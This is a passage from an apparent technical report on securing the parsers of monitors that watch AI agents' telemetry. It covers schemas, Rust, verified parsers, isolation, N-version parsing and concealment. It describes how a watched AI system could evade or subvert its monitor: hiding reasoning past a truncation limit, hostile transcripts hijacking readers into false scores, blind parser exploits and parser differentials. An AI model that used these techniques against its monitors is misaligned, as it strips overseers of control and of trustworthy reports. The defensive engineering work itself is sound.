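| 9–10 | Source | 7 (worker-07) |
| 11 | Event type | 4 (file_read) |
| 12–15 | Value | 3 (number of files) |

If the 40 sources and 12 event types are numbered from zero, the recognizer needs only a few lines:

```
if size is not 15: reject
if time is more than a day from the clock: reject
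if source > 39 or event > 11: reject
if value > limit[event]: reject
accept
```

The record has no length fields for the parser to rely on and no text for it to misinterpret. Every valid record takes about the same time to check, so a sender can't slow the parser down with a specially prepared one. The parser can still have bugs. If it looked up the limit before checking the event type, an event number of 200 would make it read past the end of a 12-entry table. The schema also has to state which byte of each number comes first, because if the two sides disagreed, the monitor would read source 7 as source 1,792. SafeDocs calls for models that specify formats down to the bits to prevent this kind of error.

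The JSON version takes 123 bytes, but it names the folder and can include details that nobody anticipated. A general JSON parser has to handle quotation marks, escape codes, Unicode, duplicate fields and text of any length. The strict schema removes most of this work, but the parser still has to handle text of variable length.

AI systems often produce telemetry with more structure. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which define how to record calls to AI models, an agent's request to use a tool is an object inside a list of messages. If the agent on worker-07 read the files with a tool, the relevant part might be:

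`{"type": "tool_call", "name": "read_files", "arguments": {"folder": "/data/reports", "limit": 3}}`

OpenTelemetry's conventions give simple types to fields such as the number of tokens used, but assign the type "any" to the message history. Messages must follow a published JSON schema, which helps, but a monitor also needs a schema for each tool, because every tool has its own arguments, which may contain nested lists and objects. The AI system's software can send the tools' definitions in an optional field. If the monitor used those definitions to check the arguments, the watched system would be supplying the schema used to check it, so the owners should install the definitions themselves.

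Some software can't send structured data in a trace, so OpenTelemetry lets it send messages as a JSON string. The monitor then has to parse text inside a field, as in NCSC's base64 example. OpenTelemetry's conventions also let users filter or shorten messages, so a gap in the message history isn't necessarily a sign of tampering.

| | Fixed record | Flat JSON | Nested trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 15 bytes | 123 bytes here | Hundreds of bytes to many megabytes |
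| What it can hold | Known events and one number | Known events and a short note | Conversations, tool arguments and results |
| Code it needs | Size and range checks | Text handling with length limits | A stack, limits on depth and size, and a schema for every tool |

### What overseers of AI systems want to see

Fifteen bytes can show that an agent read three files, but not why it read them or what it did with them. Overseers want the agent's reasoning, the code it wrote, the output of its tools and any images it handled. After the Hugging Face break-in, investigators needed agents' transcripts to discover that passages in them had been falsified. Developers are adapting standard telemetry tools to meet this demand. OpenTelemetry's *GenAI Util*, a Python library, already has types for a model's reasoning and for binary data.

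Adding more event types to the fixed record helps only with behaviour that somebody has anticipated. New behaviour would be recorded as "other", if at all, and it may be what the overseer most needs to see. Sending text four bytes at a time in the value field would not help either, because the program that reassembled the text would then be the real parser, and the schema would not cover what it read.

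More expressive telemetry therefore requires a larger parse surface, and no format avoids this tradeoff. Owners can still choose which machines are exposed to the risk.

#### Opaque text

One compromise is to accept text but never interpret it. The schema sets a maximum length, and the monitor's programs store and copy the bytes without looking for commands, file names or nested data. This works well for an agent's reasoning or code, which overseers mainly want to read.

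Treating text only as data is harder than it sounds, because every program that handles the text has to do it. Log4Shell arose because one logging library interpreted expressions in the text it logged. For text that goes into a database query or a web page, *Curing the Vulnerable Parser* recommends an unparser, the counterpart of the recognizer, which encodes output according to the grammar of the outgoing format. Many databases already offer something similar by accepting the text separately from the query.

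An agent can also exploit the length limit. If the monitor cuts reasoning off after 10,000 characters, the agent can fill those with harmless remarks and put the reasoning it wants to hide after them. Splitting long text into numbered pieces avoids this. The code that joins the pieces is itself a small parser, but it only has to handle identifiers, positions and lengths.

Opaque text doesn't work for images, because somebody has to decode an image to see it.

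#### Separate channels

Owners can also send fixed records and rich data over separate links to separate machines. The machine that receives the fixed records can raise alarms or pause the agent without opening a transcript. If a malicious image compromises the machine that receives the rich data, the basic alarms still work.

The fixed records are most useful if the operating system or the network equipment, not the agent, produces them. They could count files read, connections opened and money spent. A record could also include a 32-byte digest of a transcript, made with a common hash function such as SHA-256. The monitor could then detect, without reading the transcript, that it was missing or that somebody had altered it later.

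The separation has to continue all the way to the analyst. If both kinds of data share a database or dashboard, a hostile transcript may still reach the fixed records. The simple channel can also miss serious misconduct, because an agent that quietly inserts a flaw into a program may read the same files and open the same connections as one that does the job honestly.

#### Opening rich data in isolation

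A person or program therefore has to read the rich data. The safest place to do this is on an isolated machine with no access to the alarms, the fixed records or the office network. The machine can report its findings in a fixed record containing, for example, a transcript number, a score from 0 to 100 and a code for the type of concern. An attacker who takes over the machine can send false scores, but has only a few bytes to use against anything else.

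Even without a flaw in any parser, perfectly valid text can mislead a language model that reads it.

False scores are a serious weakness because a hijacked reader can report that everything is fine. The fixed records provide a partial check. The isolated machine could report how many files the transcript mentions, and the main monitor could compare that number with the operating system's count. If the transcript mentions three files and the operating system recorded three hundred, the monitor can raise an alarm.

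## Memory-safe, formally verified and isolated parsers

A schema limits what a record may contain, but the code that enforces it can have a buffer overflow. The monitor's owners can write the parser in a language that prevents such errors, prove that the parser has none, or run it where an attacker who takes it over can do little harm.

### How Rust prevents memory errors

A memory-safe program cannot read or write outside its own memory or use memory it has already released. In C, the programmer must prevent both errors. Java, Python and Go check every access while the program runs and release memory only when nothing refers to it. This clean-up, called garbage collection, takes time and can cause short pauses. *Writing parsers like it is 2017* (2017) chooses Rust for parsers partly because Rust has no garbage collection and partly because its code fits easily into existing C programs.

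A Rust buffer carries its length with it. If a program tries to write a 65th byte into a 64-byte source field, a check that the compiler added makes the program panic, or stop deliberately, before it can damage anything. Before the program runs, the compiler also checks that it never uses memory after releasing it. Each piece of data has one owner, and Rust releases the memory when the owner is finished with it. Other parts of the program may borrow the data, but the compiler rejects any program in which a borrower could outlast what it borrowed.

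The flaws from earlier sections fare very differently under these rules:

| Flaw | In C | In ordinary Rust |
|---|---|---|
| Source name longer than its buffer | Overwrites other data | Panic, error message or larger buffer |
| Message declared as 5,000 bytes when 31 arrive | Copies neighbouring memory into the log | Panic or error message |
| Message declared as 20 bytes when 31 arrive | Leftover bytes become the next field | The same |
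| 16-bit length that wraps round to 4 | Small buffer, then an overflow | Small buffer, then usually a panic |
| Use of released memory | May act on the sender's data | The compiler rejects the program |
| Dots and slashes in a file name | Writes outside the intended folder | The same |
| Record that takes 40 milliseconds to parse | The monitor falls behind | The same |

A panic, like any crash, can still stop the monitor from reading telemetry, but it is much better than memory corruption when the attacker is guessing addresses through a diode. With memory corruption, the attacker's chance of success grows with every record, whereas a panic stops the program before it uses the bad address, so no number of guesses will work. Developers can also confine a panic to the record that caused it, so that the parser sets that record aside, raises an alarm and continues with the next.

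Memory-safe languages did not prevent some of the worst flaws in monitoring software. Log4Shell was in a Java library, and Prometheus, which is written in Go, could run out of memory because it did not check a declared length.

### The five Fluent Bit flaws, one by one

Fluent Bit is written in C, so it is fair to ask how many of its 2025 flaws a memory-safe language would have prevented. Katz (2025), in *Critical Vulnerabilities in FluentBit Expose Cloud Environments to Remote Takeover*, Oligo's account of the five, assigns each to a class of weakness:

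| Flaw | Class | Would Rust have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-12970, long container name | Stack buffer overflow | Yes, or reduced it to a crash |
| CVE-2025-12972, tag used as a file name | Path traversal | No |
| CVE-2025-12977, special characters in tags | Improper input validation | No |
| CVE-2025-12978, partly matching field name | Partial string comparison | Probably, but not through memory safety |
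| CVE-2025-12969, passwords never checked | Missing authentication | No |

Only the container-name flaw is a memory error. A Rust plugin would most likely have stored the name in a buffer that grows to fit it, and at worst would have panicked.

Rewriting the code in Rust would not have fixed the file-name flaw. Rust's standard function for joining a folder to a file name accepts two dots in the name and ignores the folder if the name begins with a slash. The rewrite would not have blocked the special characters either, because the compiler has no rule for which characters a tag may contain.

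The partial match is a logic error, but a Rust programmer would have been unlikely to make it. The C function that Fluent Bit used lets the caller choose how many characters to compare, whereas Rust's ordinary string comparison also checks the lengths, so "s" and "source" don't match.

Rust's `match` expression makes programmers handle every combination of settings, so anyone who used it for authentication here would have had to decide what to do about passwords without a shared key. However, they would not have had to use it.

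A rewrite would certainly have dealt with one flaw and probably two. Preventing the file-name flaw, which matters most behind a diode, requires a fixed file name or a schema that lists the permitted tags.

AI models have become good at finding logic bugs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test on 21 known logic bugs, eight of them in image-png, an image decoder written in Rust. Given only the source code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one and the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Mythos 5.2 may have recalled some of these from training, since recent models could recall many of the older bugs without seeing any code. But it found five of the nine that no model recalled. A monitor's owners could use a model to review their own collector's source code.

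### What Google measured in Android

Google has been writing new parts of Android in Rust, a memory-safe language, for several years. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory errors fell below 20% of Android's security flaws for the first time in 2025. The usual share in the industry is about 70%.

Google had found one potential memory-safety flaw in Android's about 5 million lines of Rust. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in Android's older C and C++ code. These figures give a ratio of 5,000, though Vander Stoep claims only "more than 1000x".

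One flaw is a tiny sample, and the 95% upper limit on the underlying rate is about 5.6 flaws in 5 million lines. Even that rate would be some 900 times lower than C's. A more serious objection is that the Rust code is young, while people have been searching the C code for many years. But if Google has found only one in a hundred of the memory flaws in its Rust code, the density would be 20 per million lines, still 50 times lower than in C. It is hard to think of a correction that would eliminate the difference.

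Google achieved this by using Rust mainly for new code, not by rewriting Android. Vander Stoep adds that the team had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. For old programs, *Safe Parsers in Rust* (Couprie and Chifflier, 2017) similarly recommends replacing only the critical functions. Parsers are the obvious place to start. Google's browser project, Chromium, has replaced its parsers for PNG images, JSON and web fonts with Rust versions, and a monitor may well have to read PNG and JSON.

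### Suricata's move to Rust

Suricata, the traffic monitor whose memory flaws were discussed earlier, has been moving to Rust since version 4.0. According to the project, the move began after Chifflier's talk "Securing Security Tools". For security reasons, its developers now write code for new application protocols only in Rust, according to Suricata's *Application Layer Overview*.

Suricata's move from C to Rust has been slow. In *Suricata 8*, Manev and Leblond put the program at 600,000 lines, of which 27% are Rust and most of the rest are C. Version 8.0 moved the parsers for file transfers, email attachments and an industrial protocol to Rust. It also moved LibHTP, the library that parses web traffic, and the Suricata project credits that change to joint work with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security.

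The flaws fixed in Suricata 8.0.3, released in January 2026, give some idea of what such a partial move achieves. One was the stack buffer overflow described earlier, which ordinary Rust would have prevented. Another slowed the parsing of web headers, because the work grew with the square of the input, much as it did in the old attacks on Bro. GCVE's *CVE-2026-22263* (2026) lists only versions 8.0.0 to 8.0.2 as affected, so this flaw arrived with the release that moved web parsing to Rust, though the notice does not identify the rewrite as the cause. A third flaw let a sender make Suricata enlarge a buffer without limit until the operating system killed the program, as GCVE's *CVE-2026-22258* (2026) explains. Memory safety does not prevent this, because the program used only memory that it had been allocated.

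GCVE's *CVE-2024-23839* (2024) describes a flaw from before the move, in which web traffic made Suricata use memory it had already freed, and rates it 7.1 out of 10. The slowdown scored 5.3. Two flaws are weak evidence, but they fit the expected result of the move, which is fewer ways to take over the monitor and about as many ways to slow it down.

### Unsafe code, C libraries and compiler bugs

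Some Rust code must do things the compiler cannot check, such as controlling hardware or calling a library written in C. Programmers mark this code "unsafe", which allows a few extra operations and leaves most of the checks in place. About 4% of Android's Rust, or 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. If those lines were as faulty as Android's C, they would contain about 200 memory flaws, but Google had found one.

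The flaw in CrabbyAVIF, an image decoder, was an ordinary buffer overflow that Google caught before any public release. Android's memory allocator surrounds large blocks with guard pages, which the program may not touch, so the overflow would have caused a crash instead of silently corrupting memory. Vander Stoep admits that the crash reports did not make the cause clear, which delayed the response. A monitor's owners could easily dismiss a failed attack as an unexplained crash for the same reason.

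Linked libraries are probably the bigger exception for a monitor. A collector written entirely in safe Rust may still pass compressed records to a decompression library written in C, and an overflow there can corrupt the whole process. Owners therefore need to know which libraries their collector links to, as well as its own language.

The compiler can also be wrong. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's researchers found several dozen faults in how the Rust compiler checks types, one of which let it accept code written entirely in safe Rust that used memory after it was released. The risk to the monitor is limited because the watched system sends data, not source code, and can exploit such a fault only if the monitor's programmers have already written the unusual code that triggers it.

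### Formally verified parsers

A memory-safe parser can still accept messages that it should reject. A formally verified parser comes with a computer-checked proof that it accepts exactly the messages its specification allows. Developers rarely write such proofs themselves. They describe the format, and a generator produces both the code and the proof.

EverParse, from Microsoft's researchers, is the best-known generator. In its input language, the 15-byte record from the previous section would look roughly like this:

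```
entrypoint typedef struct _RECORD {
  UINT64BE time;
  UINT16BE source { source < 40 };
  UINT8    event  { event < 12 };
  UINT32BE value  { event != 4 || value <= 100000 };
} RECORD;
```

The letters BE specify the byte order of each number. The last rule limits a file_read event, number 4, to reporting at most 100,000 files. EverParse generates C code from this description, with proofs that the code stays within its memory, that its arithmetic never overflows, and that it accepts a message if and only if the message fits the description. It also proves that the code never reads the same byte twice. This matters if the sender can still change the message in memory, because a second read might return a different value from the one that was checked. The time field has no rule here, so ordinary code would have to compare it with the monitor's clock.

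The generated code checks each message in place, without copying it, and is fast enough for the Windows kernel. By 2022 it had replaced handwritten parsers for nearly 100 kinds of network message in Hyper-V, Microsoft's software for running virtual machines. An attacker may control the virtual machines that send these messages, so Hyper-V's parser, like a monitor's, may receive malicious input.

Vest, a newer generator, produces Rust. It proves that its parser and its serializer undo each other. For any valid value $v$ and any message $b$ that the parser accepts,

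$$\text{parse}(\text{serialize}(v)) = v \qquad \text{serialize}(\text{parse}(b)) = b$$

The second equation means that every value has only one valid encoding, so a sender cannot write the same record in two ways, one of which a filter might overlook. Vest's developers tested it on Bitcoin blocks, messages that set up encrypted connections, and WebAssembly programs, and it was about as fast as handwritten code or faster. Vest is still mainly a research tool.

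A formally verified parser is proved correct only for the properties in its specification. Errors can still occur where verified code meets other code, and even a trivial edit to the generated code voids the guarantee. MITRE's *Formally Verified Parsers*, from a catalogue of defences for embedded devices, lists these limits, which make its claim that users of such parsers "can be sure that they will not have bugs or vulnerabilities in their code" much too strong. EverParse also relies on an ordinary C compiler to translate its output faithfully.

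The specification may be wrong. If the description of a Fluent Bit tag allowed dots and slashes, a verified parser would accept them, and the file-name flaw would remain. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that AI has made proofs so much easier to produce that the difficulty now lies in deciding what to prove. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, adds that designers cannot foresee everything that will happen once people use a program. Anthropic's bug test supports Tolmach and Klaus. When Claude Mythos 5 tried to find the 21 bugs by attempting informal proofs of correctness, it found eight from the code alone. When the researchers also gave it the rule the code was meant to follow, it found all 21.

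### Machine-checked proofs for 123 libraries

Parser generators help with new formats, but a monitor also depends on old libraries for compression, images and XML. Verifying such code used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that its Claude models had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem.

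The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for fuzzing open-source software. Each already had small test programs that pass arbitrary bytes to the library and see whether it crashes. Claude turned these tests into mathematical statements of the form

$$\text{for every input } x \text{ smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally on } x$$

and then wrote the proofs. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") explains that a separate program, Rocq, checked them, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. No amount of fuzzing could establish the same thing. Even a record of 123 bytes has about $10^{296}$ possible values.

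Claude also found bugs that had escaped testing for years, fixed them and formally verified the corrected versions. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. Another was in libexpat, a widely used XML parser.

For a C library, this guarantee is in one way better than a rewrite in Rust, because it rules out crashes as well as memory corruption. But it is narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) counts 239 entry points, or about two per library, and a collector that calls a library any other way gets no guarantee. A parser that attributed every record to the wrong machine would still pass if it did not crash. The proofs also concern single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V and running on a mathematical model of Linux, whereas most monitors run multi-threaded collectors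 on x86 or ARM chips.

A compiler bug cannot invalidate a proof about compiled code. That advantage may soon extend to more ordinary machines. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents the first published machine-checked proof to cover a complete 64-bit x86 program on Linux, including its standard C library. For now, a monitor's owners can treat the 123 libraries as better tested than the alternatives, but should not assume that the proofs apply to the copies they run.

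### Isolating code that nobody can rewrite

Chromium's developers follow the Rule of 2, a guideline under which code may have at most two of three properties: handling untrusted input, being written in an unsafe language, and running with high privileges. The ISS products that the Witty worm infected had all three. A monitor's parsers always handle untrusted input, so under this rule any parser written in C must run without high privileges.

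On Linux, a small program might receive the bytes and pass them to a separate process that contains only the parser. Before reading anything, that process gives up the right to open files, use the network or start other programs. In Linux's strictest mode, it can do little more than read from and write to connections that are already open. The parser writes out a simple structure, such as the 15-byte record, and another program checks it before anything else uses it. An attacker who takes over the parser can falsify its output but has no direct way to reach the database or the alarms.

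The parser's output must be checked as strictly as if the watched system had written it, because a successful attack on the parser lets that system control the output. Fluent Bit can't easily be split up this way, but Katz advises operators to run it without administrator rights and make its configuration files read-only, which limits the harm from undiscovered flaws.

An attacker with enough exploitable flaws can break out of isolation. Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux* reports that an unreleased Anthropic model combined four bugs in a laboratory test of Chrome. Opening a web page then started a program outside the browser's sandbox, the restricted area where Chrome processes pages. The model also gained full control of a Linux machine through a bug in its networking code. A parser without network access should be unable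 to reach the networking bug, which is a good reason to give a parser only the rights it needs.

A diode helps less once the attacker's code is running inside the isolated process. The attacker had to exploit the parser without seeing the results, but the code can examine the process's memory, see what each attempt to escape does, and try again. If the monitor starts a fresh process for each record, the code has little time to do this. A virtual machine is a stronger barrier than a process, but its host still has to parse the messages it sends, which is why Microsoft put EverParse in Hyper-V.

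### BlastDoor

Apple's BlastDoor is the best-known parser isolated in this way. Apple added it to iMessage in 2020, after several attacks that needed no action from the phone's owner. The program that receives messages passes them to BlastDoor, which unpacks them and returns the results. BlastDoor is written in Swift, a mostly memory-safe language. Groß examined it in 2021 and found it could reach almost no files, only a handful of other programs, and no hardware drivers or outside network. He thought it would make such attacks considerably harder.

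FORCEDENTRY bypassed BlastDoor the same year because the phone copied the hostile file in a program outside it. Apple later moved that step inside BlastDoor. A monitor would have the same weakness if its collector were well isolated but a search tool made previews of attached images on the main server.

FORCEDENTRY took over a sandboxed program, and the attackers escaped the sandbox using only logic flaws. They sent a more privileged program a description of a calculation, which it carried out. Beer and Groß pointed out that defences against memory corruption made no difference to this step. A sandbox is much weaker if the program outside it accepts input that can describe calculations. The attackers could not have escaped this way if that program had accepted only a fixed record of numbers.

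In 2023, the BLASTPASS exploit worked on fully updated iPhones, even though BlastDoor had been in place for three years. It used a malformed image, hidden in a file for Apple's Wallet app, to attack an image library written in C. Apple confirmed that Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people at high risk, would have blocked the exploit. In this mode, the phone refuses most types of message attachment, so the image would never have reached a parser.

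## Diverse parsers and secret software

Isolation limits what an attacker gains from a flawed parser. Owners can also try to arrange things so that one hostile record does not work against all of their software, or so that the watched system does not know what software it has to attack. There are three main ways to do this:

- N-version parsing runs several independently written parsers on the same record and compares the results.
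- Automated diversity uses a tool to give each copy of one program a different internal layout.
- Concealment leaves the software as it is, but keeps the watched system from learning what the monitor runs.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

N-version parsing works only if the parsers fail on different records. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether independently written programs fail on different inputs. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote their own version of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They agreed not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same mistakes from every version. Knight and Leveson then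 ran every version on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program.

The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If program $i$ fails with probability $p_i$ and the failures are independent, the chance that two or more programs fail on the same input is

$$P = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \neq i}(1-p_j)$$

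According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), if the programs failed independently, we would expect 127 joint failures in a million inputs. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, about 100 standard deviations more than expected. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

The joint failures involved students from both universities. In one case, programmers checking whether three points lie on a straight line remembered that the angle between the points could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. One explanation Knight and Leveson proposed for further study is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

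The inventor of the method, Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, and three former students attacked the study for years. They said its classroom programmers had not followed a proper development process. In their own experiment, they had found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed from six programs before acceptance.

Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics should have counted joint failures, not similar faults. Quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA team had published no test of independence, and its 64-page specification prescribed much of the design, which left the programmers less room to differ. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later tested 20 programs developed by a method close to UCLA's and also rejected independence.

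Knight and Leveson seem to have won this argument, but one objection matters for monitors. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, argued that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if most of its programs make the same error. Knight and Leveson replied that giving no answer is also a failure. That is true of an interceptor, but a monitor can set a record aside and raise an alarm when its parsers disagree, so parsers that fail in different ways are still useful.

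Voting still reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Their programs failed on average 7 times in 10,000, and majority votes among three of them failed about 4 times in 100,000. If the programs had failed independently, the votes would have failed about once in a million.

### Versions written by AI

Writing three versions of a parser used to cost about three times as much as writing one, but AI has made extra versions cheap. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI programmers, giving the original specification to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. When these were run on a million inputs, two or more failed on the same input 429 times, against about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many had made the same geometrical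 mistake, using the circle through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. It removed errors that only one program made, but almost a third of the possible trios still failed, often on the inputs that exposed the shared mistake. None of the accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex agent failed, so any one of them alone would have done better than many trios.

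Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models, mostly small or old by late-2026 standards, on 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain there would have been if the programs had failed independently. Using different models helped more than using different languages or prompts. The failures overlapped most on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. This is bad for a monitor because an attacker is likely to try edge cases first.

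### Why averages mislead

Suppose three parsers each misread one record in 1,000. If their failures are independent, all three misread the same record with probability

$$\left(\frac{1}{1{,}000}\right)^3 = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$$

At 50,000 records a second, this would happen about once every five and a half hours. Now suppose that a tenth of each parser's failures have a cause that all three share, such as an ambiguous sentence in the format's standard. The probability is then at least

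$$\frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

or five records a second. The shared cause makes joint failures 100,000 times more common, although each parser is exactly as reliable as before. Testing cannot easily rule out such a cause. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no practical experiment can justify assuming independence at very low failure rates.

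Even the correct average says little about an attack. Ordinary records trigger the shared flaw once in 10,000 times, but an attacker who knows about it can trigger it every time. If $F_i$ is the set of records that parser $i$ misreads, the attacker needs only one record in

$$F_1 \cap F_2 \cap F_3$$

and does not care how rare such records are in normal traffic.

Probability is still useful for describing owners' uncertainty about what attackers know and when they will find a way in, as Littlewood and Strigini (2004) explain in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*. Adding a parser helps if it makes a suitable record much harder to find. They also argue that two defences can do better than fail independently. If designers know where one defence is weak, they can choose another that is strong there, and the two might then never fail together. A C parser is therefore better paired with one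 written in safe Rust than with another company's C parser, because an overflow that takes over the C parser should only cause an error in the Rust one.

N-version parsing also protects better against an attacker who tries to take control of the parsers than against one who tries to make them misread a record. A single misunderstanding shared by three parsers may be enough to make them all misread a record in the same way. Taking control of all three usually requires a memory flaw in each and a single record that exploits them all. If the record crashes one of the parsers instead, the owners will notice.

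### When two parsers disagree

MITRE uses the term "parser differential" for an exploitable mismatch between two parsers of the same format. The log record with two sources, described earlier, could cause one. Both parsers may look correct because the JSON standard does not specify which copy of a repeated field a program should use.

Disagreement between two parsers can raise an alarm if both read the record side by side, but it creates a vulnerability if one parser checks the record and the other acts on it. Suppose a record contains its tag twice, first as "worker-07" and then as a path full of dots and slashes. A checker that uses the first copy approves the record, and a collector that uses the last copy then writes to a file the sender chose.

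Parsers often disagree. Researchers look for these disagreements, called differentials, by differential testing, which *PickleFuzzer* (2026) describes as giving one input to several programs and comparing the results. *The HTTP Garden* (2024) did this with web servers and found too many disagreements to trace each to its underlying bug. Web servers disagree partly because the HTTP standard gives a grammar for what senders may produce but not for what receivers should accept. In *ParsEval* (2024), two libraries for reading website certificates each failed on about 13% of real ones, while OpenSSL failed on 0.003%.

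If two of a monitor's parsers disagreed about 13% of 50,000 records a second, they would raise 6,500 alarms a second. A strict schema should prevent most of these disagreements, but parsers that follow it can still disagree about numbers. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989), in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*, showed that programs cannot be guaranteed to agree when they make decisions by comparing numbers of limited precision. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic, for example, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in that order gives slightly more than 0.6, but adding them in reverse gives 0.6. If an alarm should sound above 0.6, a program that adds them in the first order will sound it and one that adds them in reverse will not. Fixed-size integers avoid this problem.

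MITRE recommends generating all the parsers from one formal specification so that they behave consistently. This is a good way to keep a checker and a collector from interpreting the same record differently. But it defeats the purpose of N-version parsing, because every parser inherits any mistake in the specification. Rebuilding each record, as CDR does, is a simpler way to prevent differences in interpretation.

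Comparing parsers with each other also cannot reveal a check that they all omit, but comparing them with a formally verified parser can. *VUPER* (2026) used a verified parser to test existing parsers for a compact form of ASN.1, and found that some did not check whether numbers were in the permitted range and some did not enforce length limits.

### Who compares the results

The code that copies each record to all the parsers and compares their results is a new single point of failure, but owners can make it very simple. Each parser can run in its own isolated process and write out the 15-byte record from the section on schemas. The comparer then checks whether the three records are identical, which takes a few lines of code or a small circuit. Hostile telemetry can reach the comparer only through a parser that the attacker has already taken over, and only 15 bytes at a time. For text, the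 comparer can check that the bytes match without interpreting them.

The owners also have to decide what the monitor should do when its parsers disagree. Knight and Leveson mention an Airbus A310 system that disconnected itself if its two programs differed by too much, after which backup procedures allowed a safe landing. In a Swedish railway system, a disagreement turned the signals red. If the monitor stopped in this way, a sender could switch it off with one confusing record. If it silently accepted the majority's result, it might miss an attack, and the majority might be wrong. It is safer to set the record aside, raise an alarm and continue. The comparer also needs a time limit, because a record that stalls one parser would otherwise hold up the other two.

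Every extra parser adds to the parse surface. Suppose each of three parsers has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that the watched system can exploit. If they all run in one process, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.9^3 = 27\%$$

and one is enough to take over the process. If they are isolated and the attacker has to control two of them, the chance falls to 2.8%, assuming that the flaws are independent. Three parsers without isolation are thus worse than one.

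Isolation does less to keep data secret than to keep results correct. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, studied a motor controller with three channels and found that an attacker had to break two channels to falsify the result but only one to read confidential data. A monitor behind a diode is better protected against leaks, as long as the isolated parser has no other way to send out what it reads.

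### N-variant systems

Independent parsers take a lot of work to maintain, and nobody knows in advance where their flaws overlap. Automated diversity can give firmer guarantees, but against fewer attacks. Pucella and Schneider (2006) explain in *Independence from obfuscation* that automated diversity works because attacks typically depend on a program's memory layout or its exact instructions.

Address randomization is the familiar example of secret software, but it fails if the attacker guesses or learns the memory layout. *N-Variant Systems*, by Cox, Evans, Knight and colleagues, proposed a form of diversity that doesn't depend on a secret. The system runs two variants of a program on the same input. One variant uses only memory addresses that begin with a 0 bit, and the other uses only addresses that begin with a 1. If a hostile record overwrites a return address, the new address is invalid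 in at least one variant. That variant crashes, and the system stops both before either can affect anything outside.

This would be particularly useful against blind exploits. With ordinary randomization, each of the sender's guesses has a small chance of being right, but here no complete address can be right in both variants, even if the sender knows everything about them.

Cox and colleagues also put a tag in front of every instruction, using a different tag for each variant. The system checks the tag and removes it before the instruction runs. Instructions that arrive in a record cannot carry the right tag for both variants, so at least one variant will not run them.

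The guarantees cover only the attacks that the differences between variants were designed to stop. A file name containing ".." works regardless of memory addresses, so variants that differ only in their addresses would both write the file to the wrong folder. Attacks that use relative distances in memory instead of complete addresses can also succeed in both. FORCEDENTRY began that way, so separating the addresses might not have stopped it. Even a successful defence crashes the program, which a sender can exploit to interrupt the monitoring.

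Harmless differences between the variants can cause false alarms. In the first prototype, the variants ran on separate machines, and even a time stamp could make their outputs differ. Cox and colleagues then moved both variants onto one machine and had the operating system read each input once and give both the same copy. This made the system more practical, but a flaw in the shared operating system could now affect both variants.

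*Double Helix and RAVEN* (Co, Davidson and colleagues, 2016) describes a later, DARPA-funded system that creates variants of compiled programs without needing the source code. During testing, two variants behaved differently on a harmless input. The researchers first suspected their own tool, but the cause was a previously unknown buffer overflow in the original program, which had shown no symptoms when it ran alone. A monitor's owners could use variants to find such flaws before deployment, even if running them permanently is too slow.

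### The case for concealment

An attacker who doesn't know what software the monitor runs cannot easily prepare an exploit for it. The Witty worm's fixed addresses suited one version of one module, and Beer could not get BLASTPASS to work without the exact version of iPhone software it was made for. Keeping the software secret takes little effort. It can also protect against flaws that can be exploited without memory addresses, since the attacker still has to know which program has the flaw.

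The identity of the monitor's software tends not to stay secret on a two-way link, because an attacker can send test messages and identify the software from its replies. A data diode blocks those replies, so the tests reveal nothing unless the attacker can learn something from the monitor's other behaviour.

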